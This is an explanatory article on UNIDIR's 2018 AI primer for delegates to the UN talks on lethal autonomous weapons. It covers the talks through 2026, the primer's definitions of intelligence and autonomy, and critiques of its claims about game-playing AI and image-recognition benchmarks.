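# UNIDIR's 2018 Artificial Intelligence Primer for Delegates to the UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons

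## The primer and the talks it was written for

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies: Artificial Intelligence* is a ten-page introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for diplomats. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published it in early 2018 for delegates to talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), roughly weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons and whose parties decide by consensus.

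Governments began these talks in 2014, and AI had changed considerably by 2018. UNIDIR worried that delegates no longer shared an understanding of what machines could do. It gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. The AI company DeepMind made it public a few weeks before delegates met in November 2017 and released a more general successor a few weeks after the meeting.

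### UNIDIR and its series on autonomy

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN. It is based in Geneva, as is the Conference on Disarmament, and has acted as an intermediary between researchers and governments since 1980. Governments and foundations fund it through voluntary contributions. UNIDIR takes sole responsibility for the views in the primer, which may differ from those of the UN or the institute's sponsors.

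The primer is No. 8 in a series that began with UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). The first paper came from a three-day meeting in March 2014, where specialists in fields such as human rights law, AI and military strategy tried to work out what governments needed to know. UNIDIR aimed to give policymakers insights and ways to frame the problem rather than specific recommendations. Later papers covered human control, ethics, weapons at sea, accidents and cyber operations. The sixth, UNIDIR's *Concerns, Characteristics and Definitional Approaches* (2017), is also subtitled "a primer", so the word alone could refer to either paper.

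Every title in the series uses the word "technologies" rather than "weapons" or "robots". UNIDIR deliberately chose the broadest category it could find. In 2014 it complained that the international debate kept shifting between objects (drones, robots), a characteristic (autonomy) and uses (targeting, the decision to kill), often within one conversation. The broad term let UNIDIR discuss autonomy without first settling which object was at issue.

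The category also grew. The 2014 paper used it for robots, machines, weapons and weapon systems, and by 2018 UNIDIR had added "the knowledge practices for designing, organizing and operating them". The addition matters for a paper about AI because much of what the primer describes is neither a weapon nor a machine. A method for training software, for example, fits the 2018 definition easily but is hard to fit into the 2014 one.

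### Authorship and date

The primer has no named author. UNIDIR credits its Security and Technology Programme on the paper's web page. In the acknowledgements, it thanks unnamed reviewers and those who provided input, "in particular Paul Scharre".

Scharre was then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, where he directed the technology and national security programme. He had already written a primer for delegates to the same treaty talks, *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), with Horowitz and Sayler. They wanted states to look more closely at strategic stability, perhaps in a working group. The 2018 primer cites Scharre's 2016 report on the operational risks of autonomous weapons and recommends his book *Army of None* for further reading.

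Suchman (2018), in *Unpriming the pump*, took the acknowledgement of Scharre as a sign that the viewpoints of CNAS "are well represented" in the paper, which she faulted for making AI seem more mysterious than it is. The acknowledgement does show that Scharre contributed, but not how much or to which passages. The citations of his work don't show this either, since few people had written on the subject at such length. His standing in Geneva also didn't depend on one camp. During the April 2018 meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on these weapons, had him as a guest speaker at one of its briefings.

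UNIDIR printed only the year on the primer. The primer cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by the Future of Humanity Institute and others, and Suchman posted her reply to the primer on 8 April 2018, so it must have come out between those dates. The diplomats met on 9 April, which gave delegates at most several weeks to read it.

### The convention and its group of experts

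The CCW dates from 1980. It supplies the general structure, and separate protocols hold the rules for each category of weapon. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that there are five protocols so far, including one on blinding lasers and one on explosive remnants of war, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. The convention has 128 parties, and because they decide by consensus, any one can block an agreement.

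States held three CCW meetings on LAWS from 2014 to 2016. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017 and has led the work since. The GGE is open to every interested state, as well as to UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross and registered non-governmental organisations, whereas UN groups with the same name are often small panels of specialists. The GGE also works by consensus. Its 2018 mandate, given in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018), required it to do its work and adopt its report by consensus, then submit the report to the annual meeting of the treaty's parties. A state can therefore block a proposal either in the group or at the annual meeting.

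The group began without an agreed definition of autonomous weapons. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe them in the usual way, as systems that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. In 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots preferred a definition based on what people do rather than what the machine does, covering weapons that identify, select and apply force to targets without "meaningful human control". A system that picks its own targets under close supervision could meet the first definition but not the second.

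### The meeting of 9–13 April 2018

The most detailed account of the week is *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018). Wareham, a participant with a stake in the talks, wrote it as coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, using posted statements and colleagues' notes. By her count, 84 states took part, close to the 86 of the previous November. UNIDIR also attended.

After a general exchange of views on the Monday, delegates spent three three-hour sessions on characterization, the group's term for working out which systems it was discussing. They spent three more on human-machine interaction, meaning the points in a weapon's development, deployment and use at which people exercise control. On Thursday morning a panel of invited experts discussed possible military applications of the technologies, and on Friday the states discussed the way ahead. They took no formal decisions, and none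 were due, since the group would deal with its report at its August session.

On characterization the chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, picked out four approaches in his summary:

- Set aside the characteristics that have nothing to do with the treaty's purposes and collect those that do.
- Put every candidate on a master list, then test each against technical, legal-humanitarian or political-security criteria.
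- Ask which functions and decisions people hand over to machines, and leave levels of autonomy and other technical features out of it.
- Start from the consequences of such weapons, desirable and undesirable, and work back.

An introduction to AI is more useful for some of these approaches than for others. A delegate testing a list against technical criteria needs to know what a learning system is and how it can fail. The third approach deliberately avoids technical thresholds, so a delegate who favoured it could have managed with much less of the primer.

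Nearly every state that spoke wanted humans to keep control over weapons and the use of force, but they did not agree on what control consists of. In his summary, Gill asked for further work on both "meaningful human control" and "human judgment".

States disagreed over whether to write new law. Austria and others proposed that the CCW agree that November to negotiate a legally binding instrument. A group of African states wanted one "at the earliest", and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, used a working paper to call for prohibitions and regulations. Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined the states calling for a ban, which brought the campaign's list to 26. China's delegation, however, told campaigners that it favoured a ban only on using fully autonomous weapons, not on developing or producing them.

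But France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new law, and about two dozen more states, most of them European, saw no need for it at that time. Wareham nonetheless wrote of "significant convergence" on the urgent need for a negotiation. Her own figures suggest less agreement than that. By her count of 21 May, at least 32 states wanted new law, and some on her list of ban supporters, including Bolivia and Zimbabwe, had not been at the meeting. The body also needs consensus to act, so five refusals were more than enough to block a negotiation. Gill's summary kept three kinds of outcome open: new international law, politically binding measures, and steps to build transparency and confidence under existing law.

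### The talks since 2018

The same disagreement continues in the talks. In 2023 the parties asked the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding its legal nature. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, gathered those elements in a working draft, or "rolling text", which he updated as states read through it. By September 2026 more than 70 states accepted this work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining LAWS, as Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). When the CCW's Review Conference met from 16 November, seven states asked it to open negotiations on a protocol. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to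 Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who writes for the newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International and sympathizes with the treaty's supporters, describes how the drafts were scaled back over the last two days. A mandate to negotiate a "protocol" became one to negotiate an "instrument", and when Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", the conference settled in the early hours of 21 November on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The GGE has until 2028 to do so, and it is still undecided whether the result will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half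 empty.

### What UNIDIR offered the delegates

UNIDIR intended the primer for non-technical readers. It acknowledged that the paper could only be a "snapshot in time" because the field was moving so fast, but it expected many of the underlying concepts to last. The section after the introduction explains what AI is and takes up more than half the paper. It covers machine learning (building systems that adjust their behaviour from data to meet a goal), deep learning, computing resources and other methods, then autonomy, the difference between narrow and general AI, and superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability in every domain. The rest of the paper covers practical uses, followed by a conclusion and a reading list.

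The paper contains little about weapons, although "weaponization" is in its title. Its list of practical uses for AI includes medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and detecting unusual financial transactions, but no military uses. War appears on the first page, as the reason for writing, and again on the ninth, where UNIDIR notes that AI is hard to test for a setting full of surprise and that an accident with a lethal system can be tragic. UNIDIR adds that lethal force is sometimes necessary to prevent greater harm.

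UNIDIR makes no proposal for or against a ban, in keeping with the aim it had set for the series in 2014. It asks states to keep talking, and to involve engineers, lawyers, ethicists, military professionals and civil society, so that militaries use emerging technologies "in responsible ways". That closing phrase is a little less neutral than the rest, because UNIDIR assumes there that militaries will use these technologies. Any of the five states that refused new law in April could easily have accepted that assumption, but a delegate who had come to Geneva for a ban might have disputed it.

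## Definitions of intelligence, learning and autonomy

UNIDIR defines artificial intelligence as "the field of study devoted to making machines intelligent", wording it adapted from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. It defines intelligence as the ability to work out the best way to reach one's goals in "a wide range of environments". That definition comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected dozens of definitions in 2007 and condensed them into one.

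UNIDIR changed Legg and Hutter's definition from the ability to achieve goals to the ability to work out how to achieve them. A system that knows what to do but can't do it is intelligent by UNIDIR's definition and much less so by the original. UNIDIR needs this change because it later treats the freedom to act as a separate attribute.

Because the definition also requires a "wide range of environments", a program that plays superb chess and does nothing else has little intelligence by this standard. UNIDIR repeats the definition three pages later without mentioning environments, and by that shorter version the same program is highly intelligent.

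Suchman called the definition of the field tautological. It would be on its own, but UNIDIR explains what intelligence is in the next sentence. She preferred to describe AI as a field that automates human activities "conventionally understood to require intelligence". Her version also relies on the word "intelligence", but it makes clear that people decide which activities count as requiring it, and that their conventions can change.

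UNIDIR notes that chess computers were at the forefront of AI research in the 1960s, but that most people today would call them ordinary computer programs. It adds that autopilots, tax software and search engines all have some intelligence, but people are used to them and call them "automation". UNIDIR concludes that machines lie on a spectrum, with no clear point at which one becomes intelligent. Suchman objected that this account presents AI's constantly receding goal as a sign of the field's success, when it could equally be a sign of the technology's limits. Chess supports both readings, because computers did master the game, but did not need the general intelligence that people associated with it. "Intelligent" would make a poor threshold for a treaty under either reading, because a weapon could lose the label simply by becoming familiar.

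### How machines learn

UNIDIR lists machine learning as one way to build AI systems, alongside others such as hand-coded expert knowledge and fuzzy logic. In machine learning, developers give the system a goal to optimize, such as winning at chess, and let it learn from data, so they don't have to write if–then rules for every situation.

Suchman pointed out an unstated requirement here, which is that a computer must be able to calculate whether the system has met the goal. That's easy in chess, where a few lines of code can recognize checkmate. UNIDIR comes close to saying this in its introduction, where it limits the lesson of AlphaGo Zero to problems with "a clear goal", a constrained environment and interactions that a computer can simulate. But its definition of machine learning omits this requirement, and a clear goal isn't necessarily a computable one. Suchman's objection seems right,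 and it matters more for weapons than for games. A commander can understand an order to avoid excessive harm to civilians, but it's far from obvious how to turn that order into a score.

UNIDIR divides machine learning into three main kinds. In supervised learning, people provide examples labeled with the correct answers. UNIDIR's example is an image classifier that learns from millions of pictures with labels such as "cat" or "bus". For each picture, the classifier gives every possible label a score. The training software measures how far those scores are from the correct label and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the classifier to reduce the error. It usually goes through the whole collection many times. Developers then test the classifier on new pictures, since it may have just memorized the ones used in training.

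In unsupervised learning, the system looks for structure in data that has no labels. UNIDIR's example is a system that groups financial transactions to help find fraud, even if nobody knows in advance what the fraud looks like. One common method describes each transaction with a few numbers, such as its size and the time of day. The software picks some centre points, assigns each transaction to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its group. It repeats the assigning and moving until the groups stop changing, and can then flag transactions far from every centre as unusual.

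But an unusual transaction isn't necessarily fraudulent. Suchman criticized UNIDIR for not emphasizing that people have to judge which patterns are relevant and significant. People also choose which numbers describe a transaction. UNIDIR calls the anomalies only "potentially fraudulent", which leaves room for a human check, but it doesn't say who makes the check or how. That omission would matter if a military used the same method on people's movements. Software might flag someone who travels at odd hours, but the pattern can't show whether that person is a fighter or a nurse who works nights.

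Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The system takes an action, observes the effect on its environment, and determines whether the action helped it achieve its goal. UNIDIR's example is AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. A system like this starts with more or less random moves. After each game, the training software uses the result to adjust the system so that it more often makes the choices that tend to lead to wins. Because each game gives only one result, the system needs a great many games to separate good moves from bad moves that the winning side happened to make. Suchman noted that the examples again come from games, where the rules tightly limit what can happen between the system and its environment.

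### Neural networks

Developers can use any of these kinds of learning with or without a neural network. A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection (its "weight"), adds up the results and passes on a number based on the total. In UNIDIR's example, the network takes in the pixels of an image and outputs a label such as "ball" or "lamp". A "deep" network has many layers between the input and the output.

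UNIDIR explains that the network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, but not how it finds the right adjustment. The usual method is to calculate how the error would change if a weight went up slightly, then move the weight in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

For example, a single connection might have a weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a correct output of 3. The unit multiplies 2 by 0.5 and outputs 1, which is off by 2, so the squared error is 4. The slope of the squared error with respect to the weight is −8, so raising the weight would lower the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. A second round raises the weight to 1.14 and lowers the squared error to about 0.52. Further rounds move the weight towards 1.5, where the error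 is zero. A deep network adjusts thousands or millions of weights at once in the same way, working backwards from the output layer.

Nobody chooses the network's final weights individually, and no single weight defines a ball or a lamp. Developers can therefore inspect every weight and still not know why the network mistook a lamp for a ball. This is one reason UNIDIR lists "explainability" among the problems of many advanced methods.

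The procedure also needs a lot of data. UNIDIR gives the example of ImageNet, a database of over 14 million labelled images, and adds that researchers can sometimes generate artificial data by simulation. Suchman found this part helpful because it shows how much these networks depend either on people's labour to label data or on subjects that are easy to simulate.

### Autonomy as freedom

UNIDIR defines autonomy as "the freedom a system has in accomplishing its goals". It can grow in four ways:

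- The system takes on more tasks.
- It works with less supervision.
- It operates for longer or over a larger area.
- It works in more complex environments.

Intelligence and autonomy are different attributes, so a system can have much of one and little of the other. In UNIDIR's example, a chess grandmaster whose hands are tied may know the best move but isn't free to make it.

Some military software is in a similar position. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, which give people assessments and recommendations but don't apply force themselves. He notes that a headquarters can have far more processing capacity than a deployed weapon, so the decision-support system may well be the more intelligent of the two. UNIDIR's example has a weakness, however. Like a decision-support system, a grandmaster with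 tied hands can still give advice, and if the person moving the pieces always follows it, the grandmaster is in effect playing the game.

A landmine, which UNIDIR doesn't discuss, is close to the opposite case. Once laid, it can work for years without supervision in places where anyone might walk. It has almost no intelligence, since enough pressure sets it off, whether from a soldier or a child.

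A mine scores very high on lack of supervision and on time, but it performs only one task, covers no ground and has no alternatives to choose from. UNIDIR's definition combines the absence of oversight with room for choice. A mine has only the first, so "freedom" seems an odd word for it. Sari reports that many in the GGE regard mines as outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. He argues that they typically just react to a stimulus and don't select a target. The CCW already regulates them under a separate protocol.

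### From more intelligence to more autonomy

UNIDIR says that more intelligent systems can decide on the best course of action for harder tasks in more complex environments. It infers from this that people could grant these systems more autonomy and that the systems "would be capable of successfully accomplishing their goals". Suchman called this inference a "logical leap" and said it was at the crux of the debate about autonomous weapons.

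A lot depends on the word "could". If UNIDIR only means that it's possible to give a more intelligent system more autonomy, the claim is true but not very informative, since armies have already given a good deal of it to landmines. If it means that doing so would be reasonable, the argument needs several more assumptions:

- The goal people gave the system is the one they actually want it to pursue.
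- The system can carry out the action it has chosen.
- It performs as well where people use it as it did where they tested it.
- Its mistakes are rare or mild enough that nobody needs to be there to stop them.

Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee any of these. It may help with the third, but how much depends on which of UNIDIR's two definitions applies. Under the longer definition, a more intelligent system is one that copes with more environments, but UNIDIR classed every system of 2018 as narrow AI, limited to a single task or domain. Under the shorter one, a system can become far better at a single task without becoming more reliable outside it.

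UNIDIR was aware of much of this. Its primer warns that systems with the wrong goals or biased data can learn the wrong behaviour, that many methods have problems with predictability and reliability, and that people remain responsible for knowing where to use them. Suchman acknowledged some of these warnings and wrote that they were precisely the concerns of those calling for a ban. She complained that UNIDIR started from the field's rapid advance instead of its limits.

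She didn't discuss two other passages that help defend UNIDIR. UNIDIR writes that intelligent systems don't spontaneously become more autonomous, because humans choose to give them autonomy. It also writes that people may want to keep a human involved for reasons of psychology, values or ethics, even when the technology no longer requires one. So UNIDIR didn't believe that intelligence alone settles how much autonomy a machine should have. Its claim that the more intelligent system would succeed is harder to defend, because UNIDIR itself warns of ways such a system could fail.

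UNIDIR illustrates the step with self-driving cars, which it says will "become trusted" to drive with less supervision as they improve. That is plausible for cars, since their makers can collect a long driving record on the same roads where the cars will later drive alone. An army can't collect a comparable record for a weapon before the war in which the weapon will be used.

### Defining the weapon by its functions

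Delegates could also leave intelligence out of the definition of LAWS. The roboticist Noel Sharkey recommended this on 10 April 2018, the second day of the meeting, in a statement for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), an academic organization that he chaired. He warned delegates against chasing definitions "down the rabbit hole of AI" and wanted them to concentrate on human control instead. He thought a definition needed only to specify that a weapon had autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting targets and applying force, whatever computing method its makers used.

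Sharkey didn't mention the primer, and his statement doesn't contradict it, because the primer doesn't define LAWS. In its 2017 paper on definitions, UNIDIR had already listed an approach based on tasks and functions, alongside approaches centred on technology and on humans. It warned that every definition covers some concerns and omits others. Sharkey's definition omits how a weapon makes its choice. A weapon that uses a fixed list of radar signals and one that uses a deep neural network could both count as LAWS, although an engineer would have to test them very differently. That difference matters when states write rules for using such weapons, but they don't need it to decide which weapons the rules cover.

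The GGE has since taken a similar approach. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the draft of 18 December, characterizes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. This characterization doesn't mention AI or learning. Machine learning appears only later, in a safeguard against systems that change their own mission parameters. The draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, changed the characterization's wording slightly but didn't add AI.

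The characterization in the GGE's final report, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026, also doesn't mention AI. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, quotes the new wording. The components now only have to be "operating together", and the system must be capable of doing the same three things "in a way that results in loss of life". In a United Nations transcript from that day, the chair explains that the characterization depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for. Sari thinks this may be too broad, because a sensor that merely could supply data to an autonomous weapon might count as part of a weapon system. States might then have to review the sensor's legality as they would a weapon's.

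The group had another reason to avoid naming a technology. When the chair presented the report the following week, he said that the characterization "seeks to withstand the test of time", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The characterization also covers old technology. Sari describes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, compares radar emissions with a library of known hostile signatures, and attacks a match without further human confirmation. Matching signals against a library takes little intelligence by UNIDIR's longer definition, but Sari counts it as genuine target selection.

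It's unclear how many states or scholars took up the primer's own definitions. Suchman examined them closely in order to criticize them, and the GGE's characterizations of 2025 and 2026 don't use them. Those characterizations are based on autonomy rather than intelligence, which fits the distinction UNIDIR drew, but that doesn't show that the primer influenced them. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross had introduced the idea of "critical functions" by 2014, four years before the primer.

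## Experiments with games and image recognition

To convince delegates that AI had changed since 2014, UNIDIR opened the primer by reporting that AI systems had surpassed people at poker and Go and could "reliably perform better than humans" at recognizing images. Each claim comes from an experiment or a contest, some of which measured less than a reader of the primer would assume.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

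DeepMind trained its original AlphaGo on 30 million moves from human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. It played 4.9 million games against itself over three days and then beat what UNIDIR calls "the previous version" by 100 games to zero.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. DeepMind already had a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, which AlphaGo Zero beat by 89 games to 11 using a larger network and 40 days of training. The three-day program can still be called "superhuman", since Lee Sedol had won only one of his five games against AlphaGo Lee. But a delegate could easily have concluded, wrongly, that three days of self-play were enough to surpass every earlier version.

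Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of the final result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). A search program then uses these outputs to explore promising continuations, 800 of them per move during training, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. After each game, the training software adjusts the network to reduce this error:

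error = (actual result − predicted result)² + mismatch between the network's move probabilities and the search's + a small penalty for large weights

So the network learns to predict who will win, and to guess immediately the moves that the search took 800 simulations to find. A better network then improves the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from in the next games.

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games. They trained a separate copy for each game, then had each copy play 100 games against a leading program.

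| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60–0–40 |

UNIDIR accurately describes AlphaZero as a single "general purpose" learning algorithm and mentions twice that each game needed its own copy. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. Suchman confused AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero in her reply to the primer, where she dated AlphaGo Zero to December 2017, the month DeepMind released AlphaZero.

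### Poker and learning

UNIDIR is less accurate when it uses Libratus, the program that beat four top poker professionals in 2017, as its example of an AI system that "does not use learning techniques". Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus without neural networks, but it worked out its basic strategy by playing an enormous number of simulated hands against itself and gradually shifting towards the choices that would have won more. At night during the match, it also calculated responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used against it.

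UNIDIR defines a learning machine as one that has a goal and fine-tunes its behaviour based on data, and Libratus fits that definition. UNIDIR could correctly have said that Libratus didn't use *deep* learning. The difference could matter because a delegate might assume that a system without learning techniques will behave in the field as it did in testing. But Libratus finished the match with a different strategy from the one it started with.

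### The limits of the Go result

UNIDIR limited the lesson of AlphaGo Zero to narrow problems with a clear goal, a constrained environment and interactions that computers can simulate.

AlphaZero's design shows why the method needs all of this. Software can score every finished game as a win, a draw or a loss. The network chooses from a fixed list of moves, 4,672 of them in chess. The search relies on perfect knowledge of the rules to work out which position follows each move, so if the simulated rules were slightly wrong, AlphaZero would learn to play well by those rules instead of the real ones.

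Suchman thought that these conditions "might be underscored as cautionary qualifications" on claims about military uses of AI. Instead, she wrote, the tone of the opening suggested that the results would fundamentally change the Geneva debate.

She's right about the emphasis. UNIDIR puts the conditions at the end of a sentence about what AI can do, shortly after calling AlphaGo Zero "a significant milestone". It is open about the limits, though. It begins the same sentence by conceding that the program has no direct military applications, and eight pages later it describes war as an environment where surprise is common. But it never connects that description to the conditions, so careful delegates could see from the primer that Go is a poor guide to combat, but had to make the connection themselves.

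The conditions would also have been a useful test for military problems, which differ a lot in how well they meet them. Steering an interceptor into an incoming missile has a clear goal, and computers can simulate the physics fairly well. Deciding whether a person on a street is a fighter has no simple score and no fixed list of possible situations, and nobody can simulate how people there will behave.

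### Image recognition

UNIDIR's other main example is image recognition. The ImageNet database has 14 million images in 20,000 categories, but the comparison with humans comes from an annual contest that used 1,000 of those categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could name five categories for each picture, and its answer counted as an error only if all five were wrong. The winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

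The human score comes from a test of two people, described in the contest organizers' paper *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Each had a list of the 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures for each category. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 more and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, got 6.8% wrong on the first person's images and 5.8% on the second's.

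The human benchmark that machines later overtook was therefore the score of one well-practised person. In the 2014 comparison, the machine lost narrowly to that person and easily beat the other person tested. This undermines the other half of UNIDIR's claim, that machines did poorly relative to humans at image recognition that year.

The contest measured more than eyesight, since almost half of the second person's mistakes came from overlooking the correct category in the long list. People also struggled with fine distinctions, such as those between the contest's 120 breeds of dog. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which reported the first result better than 5.1%, cautioned that this did not mean machines beat human vision at recognizing objects in general.

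Later research found that the contest had counted some acceptable answers as errors, because many pictures show more than one thing but carry a single label. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a check in which people found several valid labels for 40–60% of a sample. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a study which found that nearly half of the models' remaining "errors" were acceptable answers. But human reviewers could readily identify about 40% of the errors of even the most advanced models. Accuracy also dropped significantly when researchers tested models on ImageNetV2, a new set of pictures meant to replicate the original.

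The word "reliably" is therefore the least supported part of UNIDIR's claim. Machines beat a trained person on the contest's own pictures, but a modest change of pictures lowered their scores. The contest also used ordinary photographs, in which nobody was trying to fool the classifier as an enemy would.

### Training a system and running one

UNIDIR also cites AlphaZero to show that running a trained system takes much less computing power than training it. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips to generate the self-play games and another 64 to train the network. Once trained, AlphaZero needed only 4 to play.

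It's tempting to divide 5,064 by 4 and conclude that training took 1,266 times as much computation. But the amount of computation also depends on time and on the speed of each chip:

computation = number of chips × speed of each chip × time

Training AlphaZero to play chess used 5,064 chips for nine hours, or about 45,600 chip-hours. If AlphaZero then plays a game on four chips, making 60 moves and spending a minute on each, it uses 4 chip-hours, so the training used as many chip-hours as about 11,400 such games. Training for Go used the same number of chips for 34 hours, or nearly four times as many chip-hours. These figures are rough because 5,000 of the chips were from a different generation than the other 64.

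The calculation also shows that after 11,400 games, AlphaZero would have used more chip-hours on playing than on training. A popular AI service can likewise use more computing to run than it took to train. But the spread of a system depends on what one new user needs, and anyone with the trained network and four suitable chips could run AlphaZero without repeating the 44 million training games.

UNIDIR concluded from this that only a few organizations might be able to create the most powerful systems, but that many more groups and individuals could use them. A trained network is essentially a file of numbers, so it is easy to copy. UNIDIR also noted that neural networks had become practical partly because of larger data sets and more computing power. It dated them to the 1960s, which is too late. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described artificial neurons in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt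 had a network that could learn by 1958. These earlier dates strengthen UNIDIR's point, because they mean that neural networks existed even longer before there was enough data and computing power to make them practical.

Downloadable models have since confirmed the prediction. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), an article for the news site The Record, covers an investigation by the chairmen of two US House committees. They found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customize. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash have paid nothing to the developers of the Chinese models they use. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help handle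 about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

In the chairmen's joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that users can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products. It estimates that someone could remove the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen want to restrict such models, so they have a reason to stress the dangers, but the companies themselves supplied the figures on the models' use.

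A system's spread also depends on whether its developer releases it, which UNIDIR didn't discuss. The strongest models are not available for download. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put the best downloadable model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee is little reassured by a gap of that size. It cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's model could build cyberattack tools about as well as a model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

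The difference between using a system and being able to train one has also become less clear. According to the committee, federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs and replicate their abilities. If so, access to a trained system can help a competitor train its own, which makes it harder to keep the group of creators as small as UNIDIR described.

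### Catastrophic forgetting and transfer

UNIDIR gave "catastrophic forgetting" as a key technical reason why all AI in 2018 was narrow. When a neural network learns a new task, it generally loses the ability to do the old one.

For example, suppose a single connection has learned to turn an input of 2 into an output of 3, which takes a weight of 1.5. A new task requires it to turn 2 into −2, which takes a weight of −1. Training now measures only the error on the new task, so it moves the weight towards −1 without correcting for the old task, and the software loses the old skill.

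Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, added something to pull it back:

total error = error on the new task + the sum, over all weights, of (λ/2) × importance × (new weight − old weight)²

"Importance" measures how much the old task depends on a given weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. With only one weight, the result is a compromise that does both tasks badly. But a large network can usually do a task equally well with many different combinations of weights, so it can learn the new task mostly by changing weights that barely affect the old one.

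The researchers tested the penalty on sets of ten Atari games, where the top score of 10 meant reaching human level on all of them. The program's total stayed below 1 with ordinary training, but with the penalty it learned to play several of the games.

Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) then tested this remedy and four others on harder material, including 200 bird species and 100 kinds of sound, in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. They concluded that the problem was still unsolved. UNIDIR cites both papers and sensibly sides with the more cautious one. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that the penalty helps, but they still call forgetting the primary challenge for networks that learn tasks in sequence.

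However, forgetting explains less about narrow AI than UNIDIR suggests. As Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out, it doesn't occur if developers mix the data from all the tasks during training, and researchers had already built single programs that played several Atari games this way. Nobody had trained the chess copy of AlphaZero to play Go, so forgetting doesn't explain why it couldn't.

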